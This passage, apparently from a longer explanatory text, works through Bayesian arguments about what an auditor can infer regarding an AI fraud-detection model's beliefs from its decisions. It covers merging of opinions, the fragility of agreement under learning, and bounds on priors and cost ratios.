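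The auditor can calculate how strong the evidence must be by dividing the posterior odds they want to claim by the lowest prior odds in the range. For every prior of at least 5% to give a posterior above 95%, the likelihood ratio must be above 19 divided by 1/19, or 361. A single police bulletin is unlikely to be that strong.

A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 gives conditions under which two people's beliefs converge, or *merge*, as evidence accumulates. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, two people who start with different priors and watch the same endless stream of data will come to make nearly the same forecasts if neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. If only one of them meets this condition, the theorem guarantees merging only from the other's point of view. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022)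 gives the example of two people who disagree about a coin's bias, watch the same tosses, and both eventually learn the bias. But if the coin lands heads 70% of the time and one of them had ruled out any figure above 50%, that person's forecast of heads would never exceed 50%, however many tosses they saw.

*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary for this strong kind of merging. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) notes that such conditions require people to share some basic assumptions about how the observations arise.

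Two observers can also agree about the next observation and still disagree about the hidden state. Suppose an auditor and a model read an endless series of reports about whether a shop is a front for card thieves, and 60% of the reports are alarming. Both think a reliable source would produce 60% alarming reports about a front and 40% about an honest shop. Both also allow a 1% chance that the source is careless and produces 60% alarming reports whatever the truth. After enough reports, the only remaining explanations are that the shop is a front or that it is honest and the source is careless. The reports can therefore never multiply the odds of a front by more than 100. Priors of 5% and 50% rise to 84% and 99%, respectively, although both observers now forecast the same share of alarming reports.

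In this example, the final gap shrinks as the doubt about the source shrinks, but this isn't always so. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) proves that even vanishingly small doubts about how probable each signal is in each state can leave substantial disagreement after infinitely many signals. Earlier theorems about learning a hidden quantity assumed that people know these probabilities.

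With the bank's log, the auditor's and the model's beliefs are even less likely to merge. Each payment is a separate state, and the model receives one or two documents about it, so ten thousand entries about other payments don't bring their beliefs about the disputed one together. If the model's weights are fixed and it has no memory between runs, it doesn't learn from those entries either.

### Claims that hold across the range

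The direction of an update doesn't depend on the prior. If the model treated the bulletin as more likely if there was fraud than if there wasn't, the bulletin raised the model's probability of fraud from any starting point between 0 and 1. The auditor needs evidence that the model did update this way, since the pretrained models described earlier sometimes updated in the opposite direction from what their own likelihood ratios implied.

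The order of two beliefs is also the same whatever the prior. If the model was given two payment records under the same instructions and the evidence of fraud was stronger in the second, it assigned a higher probability of fraud to the second payment.

The comparison of two checkpoints in the last section also works when the switch points are known only roughly. Suppose the old version switches from passing to flagging somewhere between ratios of 2 and 8, and the new one somewhere between 1/2 and 1. If both versions have the same cost ratio and read documents in the same way, the new version's prior odds are between 2 and 16 times the old version's. If the cost ratio could have changed by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the range widens to between 1.3 and 24 times, so the prior must still have risen. The conclusion fails only if the cost ratio could have halved, because that alone could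 explain the change in decisions.

The range does not support a claim that the model "knew" the payment was fraudulent, or was 80% sure of it. If the model treated a false alarm and a missed fraud as equally bad, 80% is the highest posterior that fits the two decisions, and 50% fits just as well. If either error could have counted up to twice as much as the other, the decisions do not show even that the model thought fraud more likely than not. They guarantee this only if the model treated a false alarm as at least as bad as a missed fraud, which is doubtful for a model that the bank instructed to catch thieves. The auditor can tell the customer that the model gave fraud a probability of at least one third, provided it treated a missed fraud as no more than twice as bad as a false alarm.
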